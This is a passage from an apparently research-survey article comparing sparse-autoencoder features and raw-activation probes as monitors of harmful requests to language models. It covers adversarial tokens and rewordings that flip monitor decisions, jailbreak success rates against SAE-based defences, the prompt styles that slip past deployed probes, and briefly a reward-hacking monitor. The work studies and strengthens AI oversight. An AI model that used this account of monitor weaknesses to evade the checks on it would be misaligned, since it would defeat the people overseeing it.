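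Changing the training data helped far more. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of the held-out indirect requests that the model answered, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data cut those false positives to 1.1%, and Qwen3Guard still caught 89% of the indirect requests that the model answered. Karne did not retrain the probes this way.

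## Tests with altered and adversarial inputs

A monitor should reach the same decision when a user adds a comma, substitutes a synonym or opens with an irrelevant sentence, because none of these changes what the user wants. A test with altered inputs changes one request slightly and compares the features or the decision before and after, whereas tests of distribution shift use new requests from new sources. The change may be one any user might make, or it may be adversarial, meaning someone chose it to have the largest possible effect.

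### One changed token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much a single token can disturb SAE features. They used three open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) and four kinds of short text, including harmful requests from AdvBench. In each text they either replaced one token or added one at the end, choosing the new token to disturb the features. They repeated the replacement at every position and averaged the results.

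Their main measure was

overlap = (number of features among the k strongest both before and after the change) / k

where k is about the number of features that are active at once. One changed token cut the overlap to roughly 20–30%. When the aim was to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

Li and colleagues also tracked five individual features per text. They could switch more than 60% of these, and about 90% when trying to turn an active feature off. The features they turned off included some with clear, consistent labels, in texts where they normally fire strongly.

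The same altered texts barely affected linear probes on the raw activations. Li and colleagues trained these probes to recognise an overall property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. The probes' false negative rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points on the harmful requests. So the activations still indicated that a request was harmful, although most of the active features had changed.

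The tokens were aimed at the SAE features, and nobody tried to fool the raw probes, so the experiment can't show that raw probes are more robust than sparse-feature probes. An adversary who targets a raw-activation monitor can evade it too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested raw probes harder, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. The best linear probe was nearly as robust as separate classifier models.

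Li and colleagues also did not train a monitor on the SAE features, so their overlap figure does not measure a monitor's error rate. Suppose 100 features are active and 75 of them change. If a monitor reads 16 features from the dictionary, the three that are active might all be among the 25 that stayed, and its score would hardly move. For such a monitor, the 90% figure is more worrying than the overlap, because it means a token aimed at one particular feature can usually turn that feature off.

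The texts were also short. Most of the AdvBench requests had 10 to 20 tokens, so one token can be an important part of the content. If the changed token named the pathogen, the pathogen feature ought to turn off. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit changes the meaning only a little. The raw probe results partly support this assumption, but only for the broad property the probes detect.

Synonym tests avoid most of this difficulty. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Average overlap fell by about 30%, to between 66% and 73%, but none of the individually tracked features switched on or off. The test for switching off tracked the five strongest features in each text, so the features that appeared or disappeared must have been weaker. The test for switching on is less informative because it tracked the least active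 features, which even the adversarial tokens couldn't turn on.

Ordinary rewording may therefore do little harm to a monitor that relies on strongly active features, but it is a bigger problem for explanations. A reviewer who reads a list of every active feature would see a noticeably different list if one word changed, even if the decision stayed the same. Li and colleagues suggest that similar tests could identify unstable features so that developers can filter them out, and they do not present their result as a reason to reject SAEs.

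### Extra context and new formatting

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) reports an error rate for altered inputs, using only changes that ordinary users might make. The first part tested 27 SAEs in eight language models on 1,000 everyday sentences. It altered each sentence in six ways, such as putting an irrelevant sentence in front of it or swapping one person's name for another, and compared the features at the same word before and after the change.

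The second part tested two monitors, one on Gemma 3 4B and one on Llama 3.1 8B. Each was a linear readout of SAE features, trained on 1,200 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The readouts' weights and thresholds stayed fixed while the test prompts changed. The table combines results from both parts. Its first column of figures is an average over the 27 SAEs, and the other two show how often altering the prompt changed each monitor's decision.

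| Change to the prompt | Active features that turned off | Decisions changed, Gemma | Decisions changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence in front | 47% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Distracting task in front | 49% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about how to respond | 45% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Labels and other formatting | 48% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Word swapped for one of the same type | 13% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

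Adding an irrelevant sentence turned off nearly half of the active features but changed fewer than one in ten decisions. AUROC stayed above 0.90 throughout. The amount of feature change poorly predicted how many decisions changed. On Llama, extra punctuation changed far fewer features than an irrelevant sentence did, but almost as many decisions.

Some of the feature change comes from the language model rather than the SAE. The model's activations at a given word also carry information about the preceding text, so new context should change them. In Pythia-70M, blocking the model's access to the added text removed more than 90% of the response to it.

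The monitors were not very good even on unaltered prompts. They had AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.919, but at their chosen thresholds they missed 23.3% and 33.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 7.3% and 6.0% of harmless ones. They were also not easy to interpret, since the Gemma readout used 415 features and the Llama readout used 862. The study does not show whether a monitor with 16 features would be more stable, because it would ignore most of what changes, or less stable, because each feature would matter more.

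The redistribution study measured decisions for SAE readouts but did not train a raw-activation probe, so we don't know whether such a probe would have changed more or fewer of its decisions under the same alterations. Li and colleagues tested raw probes, but on tokens aimed at something else, so neither study makes the main comparison. Training a raw probe on the same 1,200 prompts and running both monitors on the same altered prompts could fill this gap with little extra work.

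### Tracing a failure to its features

The redistribution study makes its best case for feature bottlenecks when it explains *why* a decision changed. It starts from the margin, which is the distance between a score and the threshold, counted as positive if the decision is correct. When a prompt changes, each feature wears away part of the margin or adds to it:

erosion from feature f = −y · w_f · (change in the value of f)

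Here w_f is the feature's weight in the readout, and y is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The features' erosions add up exactly to the loss of margin, because the readout is a weighted sum.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. The earlier monitor, with three features and a constant of −5, gave the bacterium request a score of 2, above its threshold of zero. The user now puts an irrelevant sentence in front of the request, which changes the feature values as follows.

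| Feature | Weight | Value before | Value after | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a pathogen | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Asks how to make an aerosol | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Asks how to keep it alive | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |

The total erosion is 2.3, so the margin falls from 2 to −0.3 and the monitor misses the request. The third feature changed most, but the second reduced the margin more because its weight is larger. Setting the aerosol feature back to 2 would raise the score to 1.2 and restore the flag. A developer would now know to look for an aerosol feature that is less sensitive to the surrounding text.

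To test whether such accounts predict failures on new versions of a prompt, the study used five altered versions to measure erosion and ten others to look for errors. It counted a "recurrent failure" if the monitor got the original right but at least two of the ten wrong. It then ranked the cases by how likely a failure seemed, using three amounts of information. The table gives the AUROC of each ranking.

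| Information used | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Original margin minus the erosion from at most 20 features | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Original margin minus the erosion from all features | 0.965 | 0.964 |

The middle row uses features that changed greatly and in the same direction in at least four of the five versions. Choosing them did not require the readout's weights. Restoring this short list of features to their original values inside the readout reversed about 72% of the errors, while restoring features that were merely unstable across the whole data set reversed only 7% on Gemma and 2% on Llama.

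The list is only partly specific to each kind of alteration, since features chosen for one kind still reversed about 60% of the errors caused by another. Developers who know the weights can get better results by ranking features directly by their erosion. Twenty features chosen that way carried more than 90% of the total contribution on new versions, compared with 43% and 56% for those chosen by recurring change alone.

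The calculation needs the correct label y, so it can help a company debug a monitor on labelled examples but can't warn about a failure on live traffic. The result also depended on the layer, and at two other layers of Llama the AUROC in the middle row would have been 0.905 and 0.806. The study did not check whether the features had accurate labels, which a person would need to understand the failure as well as locate it.

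A raw-activation probe's loss of margin splits in the same way, but into thousands of unnamed terms. The sparse readout's advantage is that a few terms account for most of the change and each might have a name.

Finding the unstable cases was less useful for fixing them. The study retrained both readouts with 6,000 altered prompts added, chosen either at random or with a preference for those that changed the features most. On Gemma, the second method missed an average of 17.7% of harmful prompts over five runs, compared with 20.5% for random selection, but it did not consistently improve AUROC.

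### Robust training for concept models

Researchers studied the robustness of CBMs earlier. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) found that small changes to an image could make a CBM miss a concept that was present or report one that was absent. It proposed adversarial training, in which the model also learns from adversarially altered examples, and found this effective on real datasets. This suggests that fragile concepts may be avoidable. The usual training for an SAE, by contrast, does not reward stable features.

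Rasheed and colleagues later found that a concept bottleneck could make a model more robust to weak and moderate attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, argue that the two results only seem to conflict. The 2022 paper focused on whether the concepts stay the same, while Rasheed and colleagues measured whether the final answer stays correct.

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with a post-hoc CBM built on the same type of network. They used an image generator to alter pictures, either by slightly changing the generator's internal code for the whole image or by flipping named concepts. On birds, random changes of both kinds altered the CBM's answer more often than the ordinary classifier's, but only the difference for five flipped concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a set of ten easily distinguished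 classes, neither model's answers changed much.

Results were more mixed for adversarial changes. The CBM was more robust than the ordinary classifier when the attack altered the generator's code, but less robust when it altered the concepts. A bottleneck may filter out some irrelevant variation while making the decision depend more heavily on each concept. Adding concepts did not reliably improve robustness. Under the largest changes, the CBM was very slightly more stable than the ordinary classifier with 27 concepts and slightly less stable with 36.

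A generator produced all the images in this study, and flipping a concept changes what the image shows. If a bird's crown turns yellow, for example, a different answer isn't always a mistake. The result is therefore better evidence of what the CBM is sensitive to than of how often it is wrong.

Another proposal is to train the readout so that small errors in the concepts matter less. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, adds a training term that rewards a large distance between a photo's concept values and the nearest values that would change the answer. The abstract reports that this distance rose from 0.46 to over 4,200 and that accuracy stayed within 2.2% of the baseline. But these figures come from different models:

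| Strength of the new term | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | about 37 million |

The larger distances also can't be right as defined. The model has 312 concept values, each between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. If a model assigns photos to more than one species, a change smaller than that can always switch its prediction. The experiment is weak evidence that the method works, because it used only 15 bird species and mostly measured distances between concept values instead of errors on altered photos.

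There is better support for the idea that some kinds of sparsity help. Suppose an attacker can change every entry of an input by at most ε. A linear score with weights w_i can then change by at most

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

If each feature depends on only a few entries of the input, this sum can be smaller, which makes the guaranteed safe distance larger. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves such guarantees. It also finds that features from sparse principal component analysis withstood attacks better than ordinary principal components, whether or not the attacker had access to the classifier's internals.

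This does not carry over directly to SAEs, because they are sparse in a different way. Few SAE features are active at once, but each feature's value normally depends on the whole activation vector, so a probe on 16 SAE features can still have a nonzero effective weight on every entry of h.

Changing the underlying model might be more promising. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared SAEs trained on image models with different amounts of adversarial training. At a given level of sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately. If language models behave the same way, adversarial training could give a monitor features that lose less information, but this would still have to be tested on a monitor.

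### A sparse autoencoder inside the model

SAEs can also defend a model without a monitor. Like steering but unlike monitoring, this defence changes the activations that the rest of the model uses, in the hope that jailbreaks will stop working.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations h at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. They ran two kinds of automated jailbreak attack on six models, with and without the SAE. With the SAE, the median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for one attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for the other.

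Each attack used to calculate those medians was adapted to the model version it was tested on, which makes the result more convincing. The table's success rates for the first attack show why this adaptation matters.

| Model | Original model | With SAE, attack made for the original | With SAE, attack made for the SAE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
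| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On Gemma-2-9B, attacks made for the original model almost stopped working. Adapted attacks succeeded about four times as often, but their success rate was still well below the original 77.3%.

The effect depended on the SAE's sparsity and layer. On Gemma-2-9B, attacks carried over from the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that kept about 11 features active, and 21.2% with one that kept about 310. In a separate comparison, they succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5 and 51.4% with it at layer 35.

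The defence also made Llama-3.1-8B more vulnerable to plain harmful requests, which succeeded 26.1% of the time with the SAE and 18.8% without it. On a separate set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, the benefit depended on which automatic judge scored the answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 23.2% to 16.0% under one judge, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% under another, a drop within the margin of error.

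Saiyed and colleagues attribute the protection to the sparse bottleneck, but they did not compare it with another bottleneck that discards as much information. Any damage to the activations might disrupt a finely tuned attack. The link between sparsity and protection doesn't rule this out, because sparser SAEs usually also reconstruct the activations less accurately.

None of this contradicts the finding that one token can change most of the active features. The same loss of information can help a defence and hurt a monitor. Suppose an attack works through a part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the SAE is inserted into the model, the later layers never receive that part, so the attack fails. If the SAE only feeds a monitor, the later layers still receive that part but the monitor does not. A monitor that read *all* the features of an SAE inside the model would avoid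 this problem, because it would receive all the information that the later layers get from that layer. These studies did not test this combination, and a monitor limited to a short list of features would lose the advantage.

A more selective defence changes only the features that a jailbreak affects. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares feature values on the words of a harmful request with and without the jailbreak around it. It selects the features that shift consistently and moves them back towards their values on the plain request, so that the model's normal refusal can work. The redistribution study compares prompts similarly, but uses the differences to explain a monitor's mistakes.

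This defence succeeded on unseen jailbreak styles, and on all four models tested it also did better than dense steering against an attack that adapts to the model's replies. Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features. The main drawback was that the models followed ordinary instructions less well, while their scores on a general-knowledge test were mostly less affected. When the researchers applied the same word-by-word comparison to raw activations, stronger steering no longer made the model safer, so the SAE did contribute to the defence.

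That contribution comes entirely before the defence is in use. Let Δ be the list of average shifts for the chosen features, with zeros elsewhere, and let α be the strength of the correction. The method adds αΔ to the features, decodes them, and adds back the reconstruction error h − ĥ:

W_dec(z + αΔ) + b_dec + (h − ĥ) = h + αW_decΔ

The last term is the same for every input, so a company could compute that vector in advance, add it to the model's activations and discard the SAE. The SAE helps to find a good direction, but the finished defence is an ordinary dense one, with no feature values for a reviewer to inspect.

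## Use in practice: auditing data and running monitors

An SAE's features can also help people find faults in the training data before they train a monitor. Smith and colleagues used an SAE this way in their study of harmful intent, although their sparse-feature probes later did worse than raw probes on new data. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, because the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by treating every question as harmless. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed this with raw probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts.

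The fault was in the data, so the SAE didn't have to belong to the monitored model. Smith and colleagues suggest checking a dataset with a model that already has public SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before using the data to train a monitor on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in public datasets. In one task, probes had to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. A single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In another task, a feature for strings of numbers partly predicted whether a headline dated from the Obama administration (AUROC 0.78).

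They also found wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA marks as grammatical but that often did look ungrammatical. The group then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority vote as correct. It differed from CoLA's label for 25% of them. Some of these differences may be the models' mistakes, since an earlier check with native English speakers found only 13% disagreement.

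### Finding the same faults without features

Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that raw-activation probes reveal the same faults. When they ran the raw probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it scored highest on punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences that a raw probe classified as ungrammatical but the dataset labelled grammatical, and most were mislabelled. Smith and colleagues guess that such methods would also have exposed the problem with questions.

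This reply is strong, but Kantamneni and colleagues made both discoveries with features before repeating them with raw probes. A fault is easier to recognise in a list of high-scoring examples when you already know what it is.

One result on CoLA seems to favor features more clearly. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single grammar feature agreed with the three-model vote more often than a 128-feature probe did, and that probe agreed considerably more often than the raw probe. But all three were about equally accurate over the whole test set, so the single feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences. It may be useful for finding suspicious labels even though it is no better at classifying grammar overall.

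Kantamneni and colleagues see two remaining advantages of SAEs over raw probes. First, an SAE can show several patterns separately, each with its own label. A raw probe gives one score, so its highest-scoring examples mainly show the strongest pattern it has learned. If a dataset's harmful prompts were all instructions, were mostly in English and often ended in a bracket, three SAE features could reveal this, while a raw probe's top examples would mix the three patterns. Second, SAEs are convenient because websites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples for the features of many public SAEs.

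A wrong feature label also does less harm in auditing than in monitoring. It costs the person checking the data a few minutes, but in a monitor it can let harmful requests through until someone notices.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) argues that this difference reconciles the good and bad results on SAEs. It holds that SAEs are powerful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, but may be less effective for acting on concepts people can already name. The question-mark feature is an example of such a discovery, while a monitor for harmful intent acts on a concept already named.

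### Rakuten's detector of personal data

At least one company, the Japanese technology firm Rakuten, has nevertheless deployed a monitor that uses SAE features. Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from the messages people send to its AI agents before other systems process them. It worked with Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, on a detector that labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) calls this the first known use of SAEs for language model guardrails in a business.

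The detector runs a separate, smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same text as the model that answers the customer. It passes the activations from layer 12 through an SAE with 32,768 features, which Goodfire trained on English and Japanese web text. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then turns the feature values into a label.

Goodfire had no access to real messages while training the detector, to protect users' privacy, so it used only synthetic messages written by a language model. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. Goodfire compared the SAE probe with raw-activation probes, attention probes and DeBERTa, a smaller language model it had fine-tuned for the task.

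Missing personal data was the most serious mistake, so the main measure was recall, the share of the personal data that a detector finds. The SAE probe had the highest recall of any probe on real messages, and its recall fell much less than the raw probe's from synthetic to real text. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probe, but did worse than it even after extensive tuning. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection had to mark exactly the right tokens, and did better when marking half of them was enough.

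So the comparison had no outright winner. Goodfire prefers probes to fine-tuning because a company can add a new category with little training and without affecting the existing ones. That is a good practical reason, but it applies equally to probes trained on raw activations.

Goodfire's main results also apply to probes in general. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe, but it cost about a tenth as much as asking GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as asking Claude Opus 4.1. Goodfire notes that raw probes save as much, since most of the cost is running Llama.

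It is unclear why SAE features did better here when they usually do worse. Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real text may have been larger than in earlier studies, and that its SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations. Language may also matter, because the raw probe did better on English text alone. The SAE probe did better on Japanese text, but that test used a different version of Llama and a different kind of SAE.

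The result supports using SAE features as inputs to a classifier, but it has little bearing on readable bottlenecks. The random forest could use the whole dictionary, and nobody can follow how hundreds of trees reach a decision as they can with a short weighted sum. Goodfire writes that the features the probe relies on are very interpretable, but did not publish the evidence.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes SAEs as the basis of Ember, Goodfire's product for inspecting and controlling language models. Goodfire also presents the Rakuten project on its marketing pages, where it puts the minimum saving at 15 times instead of 10. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published a test of the detector.

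Goodfire's other statements are more cautious. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) cites a September 2026 guide in which Goodfire recommends against an SAE when the target concept is known in advance, as it is for personal data and nearly everything a safety policy prohibits.

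### What other monitors read

The monitors that Google developed for Gemini read raw activations, a choice Kramár and colleagues attribute to cost and accuracy. Their best probes were nearly as accurate as a Gemini model prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests with the most uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

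The table shows some of their results on requests for help with cyberattacks. The weighted error combines all the tests and counts false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The other columns show the share of attacks each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Weighted error | Attacks in very long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
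| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 3.5% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.0% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The simplest probe is the easiest to analyse, but it missed almost every attack in long prompts. For better accuracy, Google selected a probe that passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes ten different weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest result. This solved the problem with long prompts but made the calculation much harder for a person to follow.

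In these tests, one raw probe that relied on maximums missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones; another such probe flagged 8%. A harmless prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances to produce one high value. The tests did not include SAE features, but a max-pooled SAE feature could easily have the same problem.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, also chose raw activations. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an open monitoring system that the company's Sing Team has adapted to 29 open models. A small network reads activations from several layers and updates its scores at every token. It gives separate scores for seven kinds of harmful request, for harmless requests, for unsafe answers and for made-up facts. Reusing the model's activations keeps the serving overhead below 0.5%. The report mentions similar systems at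 Anthropic and Alibaba.

SingProbe's scores are named after the kind of rule a request seems to break, such as "cybersecurity and information manipulation", so a reviewer can't tell from the name what in the request led to the score. The Sing Team tries to keep the probe from learning shortcuts by pairing harmful training prompts with harmless ones that use much of the same vocabulary, which makes individual words a poor guide to the label.

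Speed does not seem to be what keeps companies from using features. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built a research system that can run probes, an SAE or a transcoder. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict a layer's output from its input. The server kept at least 96% of its normal speed with each of the three. One set of rules reads just 15 of a transcoder's 163,840 features.

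On Qwen3-4B, probe-based rules cut the success rate of harmful requests from 39.4% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. These figures are for probes, so they don't measure how well the SAE or the transcoder detects harm. The project also exposed a software fault unrelated to either. Servers process many users' requests together, and when the software didn't keep each user's scores separate, it released 878 answers that the rules would otherwise have blocked.

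Other researchers still build monitors on features. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, for example, uses linear classifiers on SAE features to detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) advises against letting SAE features trigger automatic action in a deployed system and recommends using them only to pick out cases for closer review. In one of its tests, for 77% of the features that seemed to match a concept, acting on the feature might mean acting on noise.

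All these accounts come from the people who built the systems. A company that tried SAE features and abandoned them has little reason to publish that, and one that uses them successfully may not want to tell attackers what its monitor reads. The small number of publicly reported deployments is therefore weak evidence about how many companies have tried SAE features or how well they worked.

### The cost of an SAE and of a probe

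A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters. Goodfire's SAE for the same model has about 268 million, split evenly between the encoder and decoder. Training the SAE also requires activations from a large amount of text, whereas a probe can learn from a few thousand labelled examples. Smith and colleagues call SAE training a "major up front cost", and a sparse-feature probe still needs labelled examples afterwards.

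A company can spread this cost over many monitors by using the same SAE for all of them, or avoid it by using a public SAE. A developer with a private model has to train its own SAE, and even public SAEs may need further training on chats, as in the study of harmful intent.

Running the monitor takes much less compute. The encoder of Goodfire's SAE needs about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2% of what Llama needs. A monitor with 16 features can use even less if each feature has its own cut-off, because it has to compute only those 16. Goodfire's SAE keeps the largest values instead, so it must compute every feature to find them.

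Mallagundla and Patel found a case where using features made the detector itself smaller. Their monitor labels every token of an answer with one of seven topics, so that a company can tell when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The monitor reads 150 SAE features from each of ten layers, and they compared it with detectors that read the complete activations of those layers. The table gives results for Gemma 3 4B and one method of choosing features. Its third column adds the part of the SAE needed to compute the monitor's 1,500 features.

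| Type of detector | Size with features | Size including the encoder | Size with raw activations | F1 with features | F1 with raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 2.1 million | 5.9 million | 20.7 million | 96.4 | 96.3 |
| Convolutional network | 3.6 million | 7.4 million | 9.7 million | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| Transformer | 1.4 million | 5.2 million | 7.6 million | 95.0 | 94.9 |

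Mallagundla and Patel conclude that the SAE is unnecessary for accuracy but keeps the monitor small. The size advantage shrinks once the encoder is counted, and the convolutional network scores two points lower with the SAE. The raw detectors are large partly because they take in 25,600 numbers per token, and compressing those numbers first might have closed the gap without an SAE. The 1,500 labelled features are also still far too many to read.

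Each update to the language model may require new labelled activations, another choice of layer and a new probe, because a raw probe is normally tied to one model (Bakker and Louizos, 2026). To reduce this work, Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, represent each input by how similar its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed examples. A probe trained on these similarities can move to another model without new labels. On average, it kept at least 85% of the margin by which its AUROC exceeded chance (0.5). At 85%, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.84.

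A monitor on SAE features can need all the same work after an update, and possibly a new SAE. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends repeating the tests of each feature whenever the SAE is retrained, because a feature may behave differently in the new version. The labels may also need replacing.

### Reviewers and explanations

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if feature explanations helped people correct a monitor's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) is the closest study, though a small one. It presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks SAE features by how often a text classifier is right or wrong when each feature is active. A user can ask, for example, which features are most common in technology articles that the classifier mistakes for business news.

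Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs each spent half an hour using the tool to explore a classifier of news articles. They found the rankings helpful but often wanted more context. When a feature was linked to many errors, the short excerpts didn't always show whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Some students tested their idea of what a feature meant by pasting an excerpt into the tool, but the feature responded differently because the surrounding text was missing. One student said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

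The study was about usability. It did not measure how many faults the students found, and the students did not try to fix the classifier. They were also much better prepared than most people who review flagged requests for a living.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a monitor that gives reviewers a different kind of explanation. It is a guardrail that the Chinese security company Sangfor has run on customers' traffic since March 2026, and it attaches its reasoning to the alert when it blocks a prompt. An automated process updates the guardrail when a new kind of attack gets through, and staff confirm what triggers an update. Between April and June, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new kinds of attack. Staff took over the other, which used a language with little training data, after the process failed twice. Before this process was introduced, staff labelled examples and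 retrained the guardrail themselves, and could handle at most three or four kinds of attack a month.

Nobody appears to have published a field trial in which reviewers used feature explanations to correct a deployed monitor. A useful trial would give some reviewers the active features and their labels, and others only a raw probe's highest-scoring examples. It would count how many of the monitor's mistakes each group fixed and how many new ones each group introduced.
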